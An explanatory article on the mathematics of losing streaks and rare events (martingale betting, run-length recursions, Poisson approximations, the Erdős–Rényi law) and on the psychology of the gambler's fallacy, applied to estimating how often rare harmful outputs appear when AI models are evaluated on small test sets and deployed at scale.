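# Losing streaks, the representativeness heuristic and rare AI failures in large deployments

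## Rare events in long series of trials

A roulette player who bets on red and doubles the stake after every loss is playing a martingale, a betting system that became popular in eighteenth-century France. The first win recovers all earlier losses and adds a profit equal to the original stake. Red comes up nearly half the time, so a win usually arrives within a few spins. The system fails when a losing streak outlasts the player's money. Such streaks are much more likely in a long series of spins than they seem, and psychologists have studied why people misjudge them. The same mathematical problem arises in AI safety, where a harmful output that almost never appears in a single use of a model may still appear many times over billions of uses.

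### The doubling player

Take a player who has 63 units and starts with a stake of 1. On a losing streak the stakes go 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, which add up to 63. Six straight losses therefore empty the bankroll, and the player cannot place the seventh bet, which would need 64. On a single-zero wheel, 19 of the 37 pockets lose for a bet on red, so six losses in six spins have a probability of (19/37)^6, about 1.8%. (The American wheel has a second zero, which raises the figure to 2.1%.)

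Each round of doubling gains one unit about 98.2% of the time and loses 63 units the rest of the time, for an average loss of roughly 0.17 units per round. A bigger bankroll delays the streak that ends the game, but the player still loses on average. A player who can afford k straight losses, each with probability q, gains on average 1 − (2q)^k units per round, which is below zero for every k when q is more than one half.

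The 1.8% is the right figure for six spins. Few people who play a martingale stop after six spins, though, and over a longer session the odds look very different. These are the published figures for a single-zero wheel:

| Losses in a row | Units lost | Spins played | Probability of the streak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 6 | 1.8% |
| 6 | 63 | 200 | about 84% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 200 | about 11% |
| 16 | 65,535 | 5,000 | about 5.5% |

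In the last row, a player who still wins only one unit at a time needs 65,535 units to keep the risk of ruin below 10% over 5,000 spins. That is enough to survive 15 losses in a row and place a sixteenth bet.

The arithmetic behind these figures is sound, but the psychological explanation that usually accompanies them is less well supported. According to the encyclopedia article that popularised the figures, people know that six losses in six spins are unlikely and wrongly assume that a streak of six is just as unlikely in a longer series. The article attributes this finding to "psychological studies" but cites none. It calls the error an instance of the representativeness heuristic, which means judging how probable an outcome is by how closely it resembles the process it comes from. Its only source for this is a 2009 paper by Frank Martin on a gambling website, cited for the observation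 that people who invent a series of 200 coin tosses seldom include streaks longer than five. That is evidence of how people imitate chance, but someone could include too few long streaks without ever having thought about the odds of six losses in six spins.

The mathematician Steven Tijms gives the same explanation, also without an experiment to support it, in *The Mathematical Anatomy of the Gambler’s Fallacy*, published in Chance. He writes that people avoid runs of five when they make up 100 coin tosses because five tosses come out all alike only about 6% of the time. In his account, they forget that the 6% applies to exactly five tosses. A series of 100 has 96 places where a run of five could begin, and the probability that at least one occurs is 97.2%. Applying the odds for a short series to a long one would certainly produce the error, but whether people actually reason that way needs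 separate evidence.

### One chance and many chances

A trial is one occasion on which an outcome can occur, such as one spin, one test prompt or one use of a deployed model. Trials are independent when the outcome of one does not change the probabilities of the others. Spins of a fair roulette wheel are about as close to independent as trials get, because where the ball landed before has practically no effect on where it lands next.

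For an AI system, the per-use failure rate, p, is the probability that a single use produces the failure in question. Two different quantities follow from it when people use the system n times. The expected number of failures is the average count, n times p. The at-least-one probability is the chance that the failure happens once or more. To find it, start with the chance that a single use goes well, which is 1 − p. If the uses are independent, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one goes wrong is whatever remains:

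1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 50, the chance of no failure is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, and so the at-least-one probability is 39.5%. The expected number is 0.5. The two figures differ because some series of 50 uses contain two or more failures. The average counts every one of those failures, while the at-least-one probability counts the series once. With p held at 1%, the two quantities grow like this:

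| Uses (n) | Expected number of failures | At-least-one probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 3 | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

When the expected number of events is small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one (at a 1% chance per use, five uses give 0.05 and 4.9%), and even specialists sometimes use one for the other. In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They approximate the probability of at least one harmful output a day by n times p and get 1, which would mean a harmful output every day. The expected number is one a day, but the probability of at least one is 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without a harmful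 output. The error does not harm their argument, and it overstates the risk, whereas people are said to underestimate the chance of streaks.

The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller gave the general point a name in a 1989 paper on coincidences: the law of truly large numbers. Their wording, which Singal (2004) reproduces in *Coincidences*, is that "with a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen". If a coincidence befalls one person in a million each day, a population of 250 million will see 250 cases a day and close to 100,000 a year. "Law" is a loose word for this. The mathematical content is that 1 − (1 − p)^n approaches 1 as n grows, however small p is, provided that p stays fixed above zero. (The law of large numbers, without the "truly", is a theorem about something else, the way averages settle toward the true probability as trials accumulate.)

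Diaconis and Mosteller's best example is a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice. The *New York Times* reported on its front page that the odds were 1 in 17 trillion. Diaconis and Mosteller called this the right answer to "a not very relevant question", the chance that a person who buys exactly one ticket in each of two lotteries wins both. Millions of people buy lottery tickets, many of them several at a time and year after year. Stephen Samuels and George McCabe of Purdue University calculated that the chance of someone in the United States winning twice was better than even over seven years, and better than 1 in 30 over four months, the time between the woman's two wins. The newspaper made the same mistake as a roulette player who takes the 1.8% risk for six spins as the risk for a whole evening.

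### When trials are not independent

Uses of a language model are less independent than spins of a wheel. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats each response as an independent trial to estimate the failure rate per use and project the number of incidents under sustained use. Broadwater calls this a practical approximation. Responses may be correlated through shared model state, temporary server faults or rate limits, and estimates that assume independence may then look more certain than they are.

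Suppose, as an extreme case, that 50 people send a model the same prompt, and that there is a 1% chance the model fails on it every time and a 99% chance it never does. The expected number of failures is still 0.5, since one such batch in a hundred contains 50 of them, but the at-least-one probability drops from 39.5% under independence to 1%. Dependence between trials can therefore greatly change the at-least-one probability while leaving the expected number the same. Real correlations are milder, but they also lower the at-least-one probability. The prompts in a safety test often come from a modest number of templates and paraphrases, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that such clustering always raises the chance of seeing no failure.

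### Evaluation and deployment

Before releasing a model, a developer judges its behaviour in an evaluation, a limited set of m tests. In deployment, after release, people use the model n times. This notation follows Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), who estimate in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions of queries a day. They point out that an evaluation can miss a failure because the test queries differ in kind from those users send. Even without that difference, it can miss a failure because n is so much larger than m.

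The eight test suites that Kaur audited range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, received 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, when it had some 500 million weekly users, according to Cyber Daily's *ChatGPT answers 2.5bn user prompts every day* (2025). One day of use at that rate is more than a million times the size of the largest suite. By November 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

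If a failure has a probability p of one in a million on each prompt, and test prompts are like user prompts, a test of 2,100 prompts has about a 0.2% chance of showing the failure even once. A day with 2.5 billion prompts would produce 2,500 failures on average, and a day without any would be practically impossible. A developer could therefore run the test honestly, see no failures, and release a model that fails thousands of times a day.

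That calculation treats every prompt as an occasion for the failure, which is often wrong. A model can give dangerous advice about medicines only when somebody asks about medicines. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a 1% failure rate in a rare category of request has a very different effect in deployment from the same rate in a common one. If one prompt in 100,000 belongs to the category, 2.5 billion daily prompts contain 25,000 occasions for the failure, and a 1% failure rate yields 250 failures a day. If one prompt in 100 belongs to it, the same rate yields 250,000. So either n must count only the uses in which the failure could arise, or p must be an average over all uses, including those where it could not. Mixing the two makes the expected number of failures wrong by a factor of 100,000 in the first example and 100 in the second.

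### Streaks and single failures

Losing streaks and harmful outputs are both unlikely on any one occasion but have many chances to occur. A roulette player loses 51% of single spins, but the probability of losing six given spins in a row is only 1.8%. A session of 200 spins has 195 places where such a streak could begin, so the chance of at least one is 84%. A harmful output takes only one failure, which is itself rare, and every relevant use is a new chance for it. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in 50 uses is 39.5%.

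The at-least-one formula overstates the chance of a losing streak because the possible streaks from the 195 starting points overlap. If a player loses spins 1 to 6, one more loss makes spins 2 to 7 a losing streak too, so streaks bunch together. Treating the starting points as independent trials, each with a 1.8% chance, gives 97% instead of 84%. The correct calculation has to track the length of the current streak.

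Another difference matters more for the psychology. A roulette player can work out the odds from the wheel, but an AI developer has to estimate p, usually from the evaluation itself. So a person who expects too few failures in deployment may have made either of two mistakes. They may have had a fair idea of p but failed to allow for the size of n, which resembles the mistake that the encyclopedia article attributes to gamblers. Or they may have concluded from a clean result on a few hundred prompts that p is close to zero, which misjudges what a sample of that size can show and would be a mistake even if n were small. If people misjudge streaks because they have a mental picture of what a random series should look like, that picture may have no bearing on a single harmful output, which is not a pattern in a series.

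We need evidence about how people handle each kind of problem to know whether the error about streaks carries over to those who judge how often a rare harmful output will appear in deployment. The shared mathematics is not enough to show this, because two people can misjudge problems that share a formula for unrelated reasons, and an evaluator who has the formula to hand may not make an error at all.

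## Calculating the chance of a losing streak

To judge whether people underestimate losing streaks, psychologists need to compare people's guesses with the true probabilities. For a short series, they can find the probabilities by counting. If a fair coin is tossed eight times and heads is a loss, there are 256 equally likely sequences, and they count those with no losing streak longer than three.

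Nobody has to list all 256, because a recursion, a rule that builds each answer from earlier ones, does the work. A sequence of eight tosses with no streak longer than three must open with zero, one, two or three losses and then a win. Whatever follows that win is a shorter sequence, and it too must have no streak longer than three. So the count for eight tosses is the sum of the counts for seven, six, five and four tosses. For three tosses or fewer every sequence qualifies, which gives the starting values 1, 2, 4 and 8, and from there each entry is the sum of the four before it:

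| Tosses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences with no streak longer than three | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 29 | 56 | 108 | 208 |

The chance of getting through eight tosses without four losses in a row is therefore 208/256, or 0.8125. The other 48 sequences, 18.75% of the total, contain a streak of at least four. Four tosses produce four losses 6.25% of the time, so doubling the number of tosses triples the risk. The mathematician Mark Schilling described this method in a 1990 article.

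### Unequal odds

On a roulette wheel a bet on red loses slightly more often than it wins, so a sequence with many losses is more probable than one with few, and counting alone no longer gives the answer. Fazekas, Karácsony and Libor (2010), in *Longest runs in coin tossing*, prove a version of the recursion that keeps track of the number of losses. It sorts the 208 sequences like this:

| Losses in eight trials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
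|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences with no streak longer than three | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 65 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Four losses in eight trials can be arranged in 70 ways. Five of these put all four losses in a row, which leaves 65 without a streak of four. Across all possible numbers of losses, 208 sequences have no streak of four or more. If q is the chance of losing a single trial, each sequence with j losses has probability q^j × (1 − q)^(8 − j). Adding up the probabilities of the 208 sequences gives the chance of avoiding a streak, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of having one. For even-money bets on a single-zero roulette wheel, where q = 19/37, the chance of at least four straight losses in eight spins is 20.5%.

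Sorting sequences this way becomes laborious over 200 spins. MathPages' *Bernoulli Trials* has a rule that fits on one line. Write P(n) for the probability of at least one streak of k losses within the first n trials. Then

P(n) = P(n − 1) + [1 − P(n − k − 1)] × (1 − q) × q^k

The rule splits the event into two cases. Either a streak has already happened by trial n − 1, or the first one finishes on trial n. The second case requires losses on the last k trials, a win just before them, and no streak before that win. (Without the win, the streak would have reached length k one trial sooner.) The starting values are P(n) = 0 for every n below k, and P(k) = q^k. A spreadsheet with 200 rows is enough to calculate that a player has an 84.4% chance of six straight losses at some point in 200 spins.

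When k = 1, a streak is a single failure, and the rule reduces to 1 − (1 − q)^n, the probability of at least one failure in n trials.

### Counting the places where a streak can start

The recursion gives the right number but little intuition for why it is so large. *Long Run Predictions* (Schilling, 1994) gives a more intuitive argument. Except on the first trial, a losing streak can begin only right after a win, because a loss that follows another loss continues an existing streak. In 250 tosses of a fair coin, we expect about 125 wins. Roughly half of them are followed by a loss, which gives about 63 streaks of at least one loss. About half of those continue to a second loss, which gives 32 streaks of at least two. The number keeps halving with each further loss, to 16, 8, 4, 2, and finally one streak of at least seven.

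So a losing streak of seven is about what you should expect in 250 tosses. The exact chance of a streak of at least six losses is 87%, of at least seven is 63%, and of at least eight is 38%.

The same reasoning gives a formula for any odds. A streak of at least k losses begins on the first trial with probability q^k. After that there are n − k places where it could begin and still have room to finish, and at each of them it needs a win followed by k losses, which has probability (1 − q)q^k. The expected number of separate streaks is the sum:

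λ = q^k + (n − k)(1 − q)q^k

For four losses in eight tosses of a fair coin, λ is 1/16 + 4 × 1/32 = 0.1875, exactly the probability that counting gave. The two agree because eight tosses cannot contain two separate streaks of four, which would take nine tosses including the win between them. In a longer series, several streaks can occur, so the expected number of streaks exceeds the probability of at least one. For six losses in 200 spins, λ is 1.75, which is too large to be a probability.

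To turn λ into a probability, use the fact that a large number of rare events that barely affect one another follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of no event at all is e^(−λ). The chance of at least one streak is then approximately

1 − exp(−[q^k + (n − k)(1 − q)q^k])

where exp(x) means e^x. For six losses in 200 spins this gives about 83%, a little under the exact 84%. The formula appears in *Hearing Distant Echoes*, a chapter on the statistics of DNA, where biologists want to know whether a long run of one kind of chemical letter is remarkable or just what chance would produce.

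The approximation is good enough for most purposes. For seven straight heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, *Runs in coin tossing* (2014) gives an exact probability of 31.8% and an approximation of 31.0%. At 500 tosses the figures are 86.4% and 85.5%, and at 1,500 they differ by about 0.05 percentage points. Mathematicians can also bound the error without knowing the exact answer. In *Poisson Approximation and the Chen-Stein Method*, Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1990) estimate a 6.06% chance that a run of 14 heads begins in the first 2,047 tosses, and prove that this estimate is off by less than 0.01 percentage points.

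### Why overlapping windows mislead

Treating every window of six spins as independent gave 97% for 200 spins instead of 84%. The eight-toss case shows the same error on a smaller scale. It has five windows of four tosses, each with a 1/16 chance of being all losses. If the windows were independent, the chance of at least one being all losses would be 1 − (15/16)^5, or 27.6%, but the true chance is 18.75%.

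The 256 sequences contain 80 all-loss windows (five positions with 16 sequences each), but only 48 sequences contain at least one. The sequence of eight straight losses alone contains five. The average number of all-loss windows per sequence is right, but it is a mistake to assume that each window falls in a different sequence.

In 200 spins of roulette, the expected number of six-spin windows that are all losses is 3.58, about twice the expected number of separate streaks. Because a streak of six has a 51% chance of continuing, all-loss windows come in clumps, with an average size of 1/(1 − q), or about 2.06 on this wheel. Counting only streaks that follow a win keeps one window from each clump. Arratia and colleagues point out that the Poisson approximation is not valid without this step. A longer series does not fix this, because it adds more clumps without making them smaller.

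### How the risk grows with play

The exact rule gives these figures for bets on red at a single-zero wheel:

| Losses in a row | Chance in 200 spins | Chance in 5,000 spins | Average wait for the first such streak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84.4% | practically 100% | 110 spins |
| 10 | 11.3% | 95.6% | 1,610 spins |
| 15 | 0.41% | 10.5% | about 45,100 spins |
| 16 | 0.21% | 5.5% | about 87,900 spins |

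While a streak is still rare, its chance grows almost in proportion to the number of spins. Playing 5,000 spins instead of 200, which is 25 times as many, makes 15 straight losses about 25 times as likely. The chance of ten straight losses is already 11.3% over 200 spins, so it can't grow 25-fold and instead levels off near 100%. A player who would be ruined by ten straight losses has about an eight in nine chance of getting through 200 spins, but will almost surely be ruined over 5,000.

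Down the columns, each extra loss in a rare streak roughly halves its chance. This makes it expensive to protect a martingale bettor against ruin. Raising the bankroll from 32,767 units to 65,535 only cuts the risk of ruin over 5,000 spins from 10.5% to 5.5%.

The waits in the last column come from a short argument. To lose six in a row, a player must first lose five in a row and then play one more spin. With probability q that spin completes the streak. Otherwise the player has won, and the whole wait starts again. Writing W(k) for the average wait for k losses,

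W(k) = W(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − q)W(k)

and so W(k) = [W(k − 1) + 1]/q. Starting from W(0) = 0, the waits on the roulette wheel are 1.9, 5.7, 13.1, 27.5, 55.5 and 110 spins. The first steps are steeper, but from the third loss on, each extra loss roughly doubles the wait. The general solution is

W(k) = (1 − q^k)/((1 − q)q^k)

A broader formula in *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k* (2023) gives the same mean wait. *Moments for generalizations of a coin flip game* (2026) has recursive formulas for the averages of higher powers of the wait, which can be used to calculate how much the wait varies.

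The wait for a first streak of six losses varies a great deal. Half of all players have had one by spin 78, but the average wait is 110 spins because a minority of players wait for hundreds. A player who has gone 300 spins without such a streak, and has just won, will wait another 110 spins on average, the same as a player who is just starting.

The average wait for six straight losses is about 110 spins, about twice as long as one might expect from the 1-in-55 chance that six given spins are all losses. Six-spin windows with only losses occur about once every 55 spins in the long run, but they come in clumps of about two, so the gaps between clumps are about twice as long.

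### The longest streak grows with the logarithm

So far we have fixed the length of the streak. We can also ask how long the longest losing streak in n trials will be.

Schilling's halving argument already contains a rough answer. About n(1 − q)q^R streaks reach a length of at least R, and the longest should be near the value of R at which this expected number falls to one. Solving for R gives

R = log(n(1 − q)), with logarithms to base 1/q

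Making a streak one loss longer multiplies the expected number of such streaks by q, the probability of a loss, so the series must be 1/q times as long to keep that number the same. With a fair coin, doubling the number of tosses adds one to the predicted longest streak. On the roulette wheel, the formula predicts a longest losing streak of 6.9 in 200 spins, 11.7 in 5,000, and only 19.6 in a million.

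Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved a rigorous version of this law in 1970. Erdős and Révész restate it in *On the Length of the Longest Head-Run*. For any number slightly below 1 and any number slightly above 1, the longest run of heads in N tosses of a fair coin will, with probability 1, eventually stay between those two multiples of log₂ N. *An Alternative Proof of an Erdős-Rényi Law* (2026) gives the corresponding result for a biased coin that lands heads with probability p, where the logarithm has base 1/p. The question came out of a teaching experiment by T. Varga, according to a review of Erdős and Révész (1975), *On a problem of T. Varga*.

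Because the expected longest streak grows so slowly with n, the formula works even when n is a rough guess. On August 18, 1913, black came up 26 times in a row at the Monte Carlo casino. The chance that 26 given spins all land on the same colour is about 1 in 68 million. Schilling estimates that honest roulette wheels had made half a billion spins in history. For that many spins, the formula predicts a longest streak of 27, with a 95% range of 26 to 32, so a record of 26 is unsurprising. Doubling the number of spins would raise the prediction by only about one.

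Streaks in sport are harder to predict because players differ and the odds change from game to game. Joe DiMaggio holds the baseball record, with a hit in 56 consecutive games. A rough calculation that pools the careers of the top fifth of hitters predicts a record of 43, and 56 is at the upper end of the 95% range. Chance alone could perhaps explain DiMaggio's streak, but the prediction fits much less well than it does for roulette.

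People who look at a series of coin tosses notice runs of tails as well as runs of heads. To account for both, Schilling records whether each toss after the first matches the one before. With a fair coin, matches and mismatches are equally likely and independent, and seven matches in a row mean eight identical tosses. The results for heads alone therefore apply to runs of either kind once one is added to the length. For example, 63% of series of 250 tosses contain a run of at least eight heads or eight tails. Fazekas and colleagues show that if the coin is biased, the longest run in a long series almost always consists of the more probable outcome.

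### Why the spread hardly changes

The longest streak in a million trials is longer than the longest in a thousand, but its length varies about as much around the predicted length R. Let c be the distance from R. The expected number of streaks of length R + c or more is n(1 − q)q^(R + c). Since R is the length at which n(1 − q)q^R equals one, this expected number is q^c. The chance that the longest streak is shorter than R + c is therefore about exp(−q^c), which doesn't depend on n.

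Gordon, Schilling and Waterman (1986), in *An Extreme Value Theory for Long Head Runs*, make this precise. Every win is followed by a losing streak of some length, possibly zero, and these lengths are independent of one another. The longest streak is the largest of about n(1 − q) such lengths. Its variance is very nearly

π²/(6 × [ln(1/q)]²) + 1/12

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a fair coin that makes a standard deviation of 1.87 tosses, whether the series has a thousand tosses or a billion, and for the roulette wheel it is 1.95. The 1/12 allows for the fact that streaks come in whole numbers. Whole numbers also cause a tiny wobble that never dies out as n grows, so strictly speaking the distribution has no limit, though for a fair coin the wobble shifts the average by less than two millionths of a toss.

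The distribution of the longest streak is lopsided. For a fair coin, the 95% range runs from 1.9 tosses below the predicted length to 5.3 above it, so the longest streak can easily be several tosses longer than predicted but is rarely several tosses shorter. Fazekas and colleagues compared the large-n theory with exact values for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. They found the theory poor at 250 tosses or fewer, good from about 1,000, and practically exact beyond 3,000. The recursion is therefore safer for a short series, such as an evening of roulette.

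### Streaks outside the casino

The same arithmetic can show whether a streak is suspicious. In 1992 a judge in Los Angeles ordered a recount in a local election, and observers noticed that one candidate's ballots often came in long runs, including eight in a row in one precinct. The candidate had 51.6% of the 252 votes there. Schilling's formula gives an expected longest run of 7.3, so a run of eight was no evidence of tampering.

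Suppose an AI system fails 10% of its tasks, each independently of the others. The chance that four given tasks all fail is 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 tasks, however, the expected number of separate streaks of four or more failures is 0.0001 + 9,996 × 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 0.90, and the chance of at least one is about 59%. Such a streak is therefore more likely than not even when the system is working exactly as before, though an engineer who saw one might well conclude that something had broken.

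At these odds, each additional failure makes a streak ten times rarer. In 10,000 tasks, a streak of three failures is practically certain, while a streak of five has a probability of 8.6% and a streak of six 0.9%. An alarm set to go off after four straight failures would therefore give a false alarm in most batches of this size, while one set to go off after six would do so in fewer than one batch in a hundred.

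These calculations assume that failures are independent and that the failure rate is constant. *Longest run for q-binary trials* (2026) relaxes the assumption of a constant rate and derives the exact distribution of the longest run when the odds shift from trial to trial by a geometric rule. Independence is probably the bigger worry for a deployed system, since a server fault or a batch of similar requests can make failures cluster. Gordon and colleagues note that their approach extends to series in which each outcome depends on the one before. Suppose the system fails 30% of the time straight after a failure and 7.8% of the time straight after a success. It still fails 10% of its tasks overall, but the expected number of separate streaks of four or more failures in 10,000 tasks rises from 0.9 under independence to about 19.

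The same clustering lowers the chance of seeing any failure at all, from 88% to 81% in a batch of 20 tasks.

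## Why people expect streaks to be shorter than they are

The best-known explanation of why long streaks surprise people is the representativeness heuristic. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, proposed that when people can't easily calculate the probability of an outcome, they judge it by how similar the outcome is to the population it comes from and how well it shows the typical features of the process that produced it.

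People expect a series of fair coin tosses to look jumbled and to contain about as many heads as tails. That is roughly right for a long series, but they mistakenly expect the same of every short segment. In an example from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people regard HTHTTH as more likely than HHHTTT, which looks too orderly, and more likely than HHHHTH, which seems to have too many heads. In fact, each sequence has a probability of 1 in 64. People who expect every short segment to resemble the whole series will think six losses in a row look wrong wherever they occur, regardless of how many chances a long series provides for such a streak.

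The most famous evidence for this account comes from a study in which Kahneman and Tversky told respondents that a survey had covered all families of six children in a city, and that in 72 of them the births came in the order GBGBBG (G for a girl, B for a boy). The respondents estimated how many families had the order BGBBBB. All exact orders of six births are equally likely, so the best answer is 72, but 75 of the 92 respondents gave a lower number. Part of the reason might be that they were thinking of families with five boys in any order, which are rarer than families with three (6 of the 64 possible orders have five boys, and 20 have three). That can't be the whole explanation, because people also judged BBBGGG less likely than a more mixed order with three boys and three girls.

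Much of the result seems to come from the wording. When psychologists repeated the experiment decades later with 388 students, 71.5% of those who saw the original wording judged the less mixed order to be rarer. Other students saw a reversed version, in which 72 families had the less mixed order and the students had to estimate how many had the more mixed one. Only 17% of this group judged the less mixed order to be rarer, while 57% judged it to be more common. People apparently assume that the case they are given is the usual one and the case they have to estimate is the unusual one. If resemblance played no part, 71.5% and 57% should have been about equal, so it probably has a modest effect here, but the main evidence for the representativeness heuristic has to come from other experiments.

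### The gambler's fallacy

*Belief in the law of small numbers* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1971) described a closely related mistake a year before the family problem. The law of large numbers applies only to large samples, but people who believe in the "law of small numbers" expect even a small sample to closely resemble its population.

They illustrated it with a sample of 50 children from a city where the average IQ is 100. The first child tested has an IQ of 150. The other 49 should still average 100, so the expected average for the whole sample is (150 + 49 × 100)/50, or 101. Many people expect 100, which could only be right if the remaining children tended to score below average to make up for the first.

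The gambler's fallacy is the same belief applied to a series. After a streak of one outcome, people think the other outcome has become more likely. The proportion of heads does tend to return to one half, but this doesn't require any extra tails. If a coin lands heads ten times and someone tosses it another 1,000 times, the expected total is 510 heads out of 1,010, or 50.5%. Tversky and Kahneman say that chance dilutes a deviation like this surplus of ten heads, which on average remains but becomes a smaller share of the total.

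People who commit the fallacy may expect any small group of outcomes to look balanced without believing that a coin corrects itself. *Beliefs underlying random sampling* reports in-depth interviews on a similar sampling problem, which gave little evidence that people believe in a balancing mechanism.

Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, measured how strong the fallacy is. Their participants were 104 customers of a food court in Pittsburgh and 308 students at Berkeley, who had a chance of winning more money if their answers were accurate. A computer had simulated a million sets of ten flips of a fair coin. Looking only at the sets that began with a given number of heads, participants estimated how often the next flip was heads as well. The correct answer is 50% every time. These were the students' average answers:

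| Heads so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for another head | 50% | 45% | 41% | 38% | 35% |

In Pittsburgh the average after nine heads was 32%, or 37% without the people who seemed to have misunderstood the question.

None of these errors is large, but a streak needs every flip to go the same way, so the errors multiply. The students' averages imply that six flips all land heads between 0.5% and 0.6% of the time. The true figure is 1.6%, about three times as high. Anyone who really held these beliefs would badly underestimate how often long streaks occur.

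However, fewer than half of the participants showed the gambler's fallacy. The median answer among the students was 50% for every length of streak, and 44% of them answered 50% to every question. Of the rest, two-thirds never went above 50%, and nobody consistently erred in the other direction, so the gambler's fallacy was by far the most common error. Benjamin and colleagues think the effect was weaker than in earlier experiments, most of which paid nothing for accuracy. In one of those, by Rapoport and Budescu, the average estimate was 30% after only three heads. Other researchers have found signs of the fallacy where mistakes matter, in casino gambling and in the decisions of judges and loan officers.

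In another question, the Berkeley students learned that five flips, chosen at random from anywhere in a set, were all heads. They then estimated the chance that another randomly chosen flip was heads. The average answer was 37% for sets of ten flips and about 40% for sets of a thousand or a million, close to the answers after five heads in a row. This fits the idea that people expect balance in any small sample, however it is chosen. A belief that tails is due after a run of heads would not explain these answers, because the five flips could be hundreds of thousands of places apart.

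### Sequences that people invent

The teaching experiment by T. Varga that led to the Erdős–Rényi law is also a popular demonstration of how people misjudge streaks. *Making Heads and Tails of Generation Loss* (Renelle, Budgett and Chernoff, 2022) reprints a description of it by the mathematician Pál Révész. Varga divided a class of schoolchildren in two. Each child in one half tossed a coin 200 times and recorded the results, while each child in the other half invented a random-looking series of 200. Varga then collected the slips and tried to sort them back into the two groups, mostly with success. He looked for runs longer than five, because most children who invented a series were afraid to write a run longer than four.

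The rule works because about 96.5% of real series of 200 tosses contain a run of at least six heads or six tails, so Varga would misclassify only about one real series in 29. He would also misclassify any series in which a child had invented a run that long.

Psychologists noticed that people avoid repetition long before anyone connected this with the representativeness heuristic. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote that a series made up by someone without training in probability would have too few runs. In the same year, R. L. Solomon reported an experiment in which he told 192 psychology students that he was testing telepathy. He held a stack of five pennies and tried to "send" the students the face of each one, and they wrote down their guesses. He was mainly interested in whether they avoided repeating themselves. He noted that earlier research had often shown that "organisms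 tend to avoid the repetition of responses" when they have two choices. Renelle and colleagues trace this idea to studies of rats in mazes, as well as of people comparing weights and a radio audience taking part in telepathy tests.

The tendency of rats to alternate their turns makes it harder to use invented sequences as evidence of what people believe about chance. A rat that turns left because it turned right last time presumably has no opinion about what a random series looks like. If people have a similar habit of varying their responses, the series they invent will contain too few streaks even if they know how common streaks are.

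The psychologist Yaakov Kareev pointed out that people who invent ten coin tosses may also switch between heads and tails too often because they are aiming for a typical series. The most common number of heads in ten tosses is five, which occurs in 252 of the 1,024 possible series. But a series with exactly five heads switches an average of five times out of nine opportunities, compared with four and a half across all possible series. So someone who correctly remembers that five heads is the most common result, and aims for it every time, will switch too often.

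Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017), in *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?*, point out that psychologists have mostly inferred belief in the fallacy from how people make up sequences. Direct evidence is scarcer outside research on problem gamblers, who often voice the belief when they think aloud as they play. Asking people to judge a sequence tests their beliefs about chance more directly than asking them to invent one. In a 1983 test by Green, pupils aged 11 to 16 saw two sequences and had to choose the random one. Most chose wrongly, and the reasons they gave mentioned the length of the runs. These answers suggest that the pupils found long runs suspicious, but do not show how probable they thought such runs were.

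### When some patterns really are rarer

In 2009 Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren suggested that people's expectations may be right for the random series they actually see. Most of us have seen only short series of coin tosses, perhaps 20 or 30 at most, and in a short series some patterns are less likely to turn up than others, even with a fair coin.

In four tosses of a fair coin, HHHH and HHHT each have a 1-in-16 chance. A series of 20 tosses has 17 places where a pattern of four could start, so each pattern occurs 17/16 times on average, or about 1.06. But HHHT appears at least once in 74.6% of 20-toss series, and HHHH in only 47.8%.

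Suppose the last three tosses were heads, so that both patterns need one more toss. If the next toss is tails, HHHT is complete and HHHH now needs four more heads in a row. If it is heads, HHHH is complete, but HHHT still needs only one tail because the last three tosses are still heads. HHHT therefore appears whenever a streak of three or more heads ends before the series does, whereas HHHH needs a streak of at least four.

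HHHH makes up for its absences by arriving in clumps, just like the all-loss windows at the roulette table. In the series where it occurs at all, it occurs 2.2 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for HHHT. The same kind of calculation works for other patterns:

| Pattern | Chance of at least one in 20 tosses | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|
| HHHT | 74.6% | 16 tosses |
| HHTT | 74.6% | 16 tosses |
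| HTTH | 69.1% | 18 tosses |
| HTHT | 64.3% | 20 tosses |
| HHHH | 47.8% | 30 tosses |

The more a pattern can overlap with itself, the more its occurrences clump together and the longer the average wait for it. HHHH overlaps with itself more than any other pattern in the table, so it is the pattern people most often miss when they watch short series.

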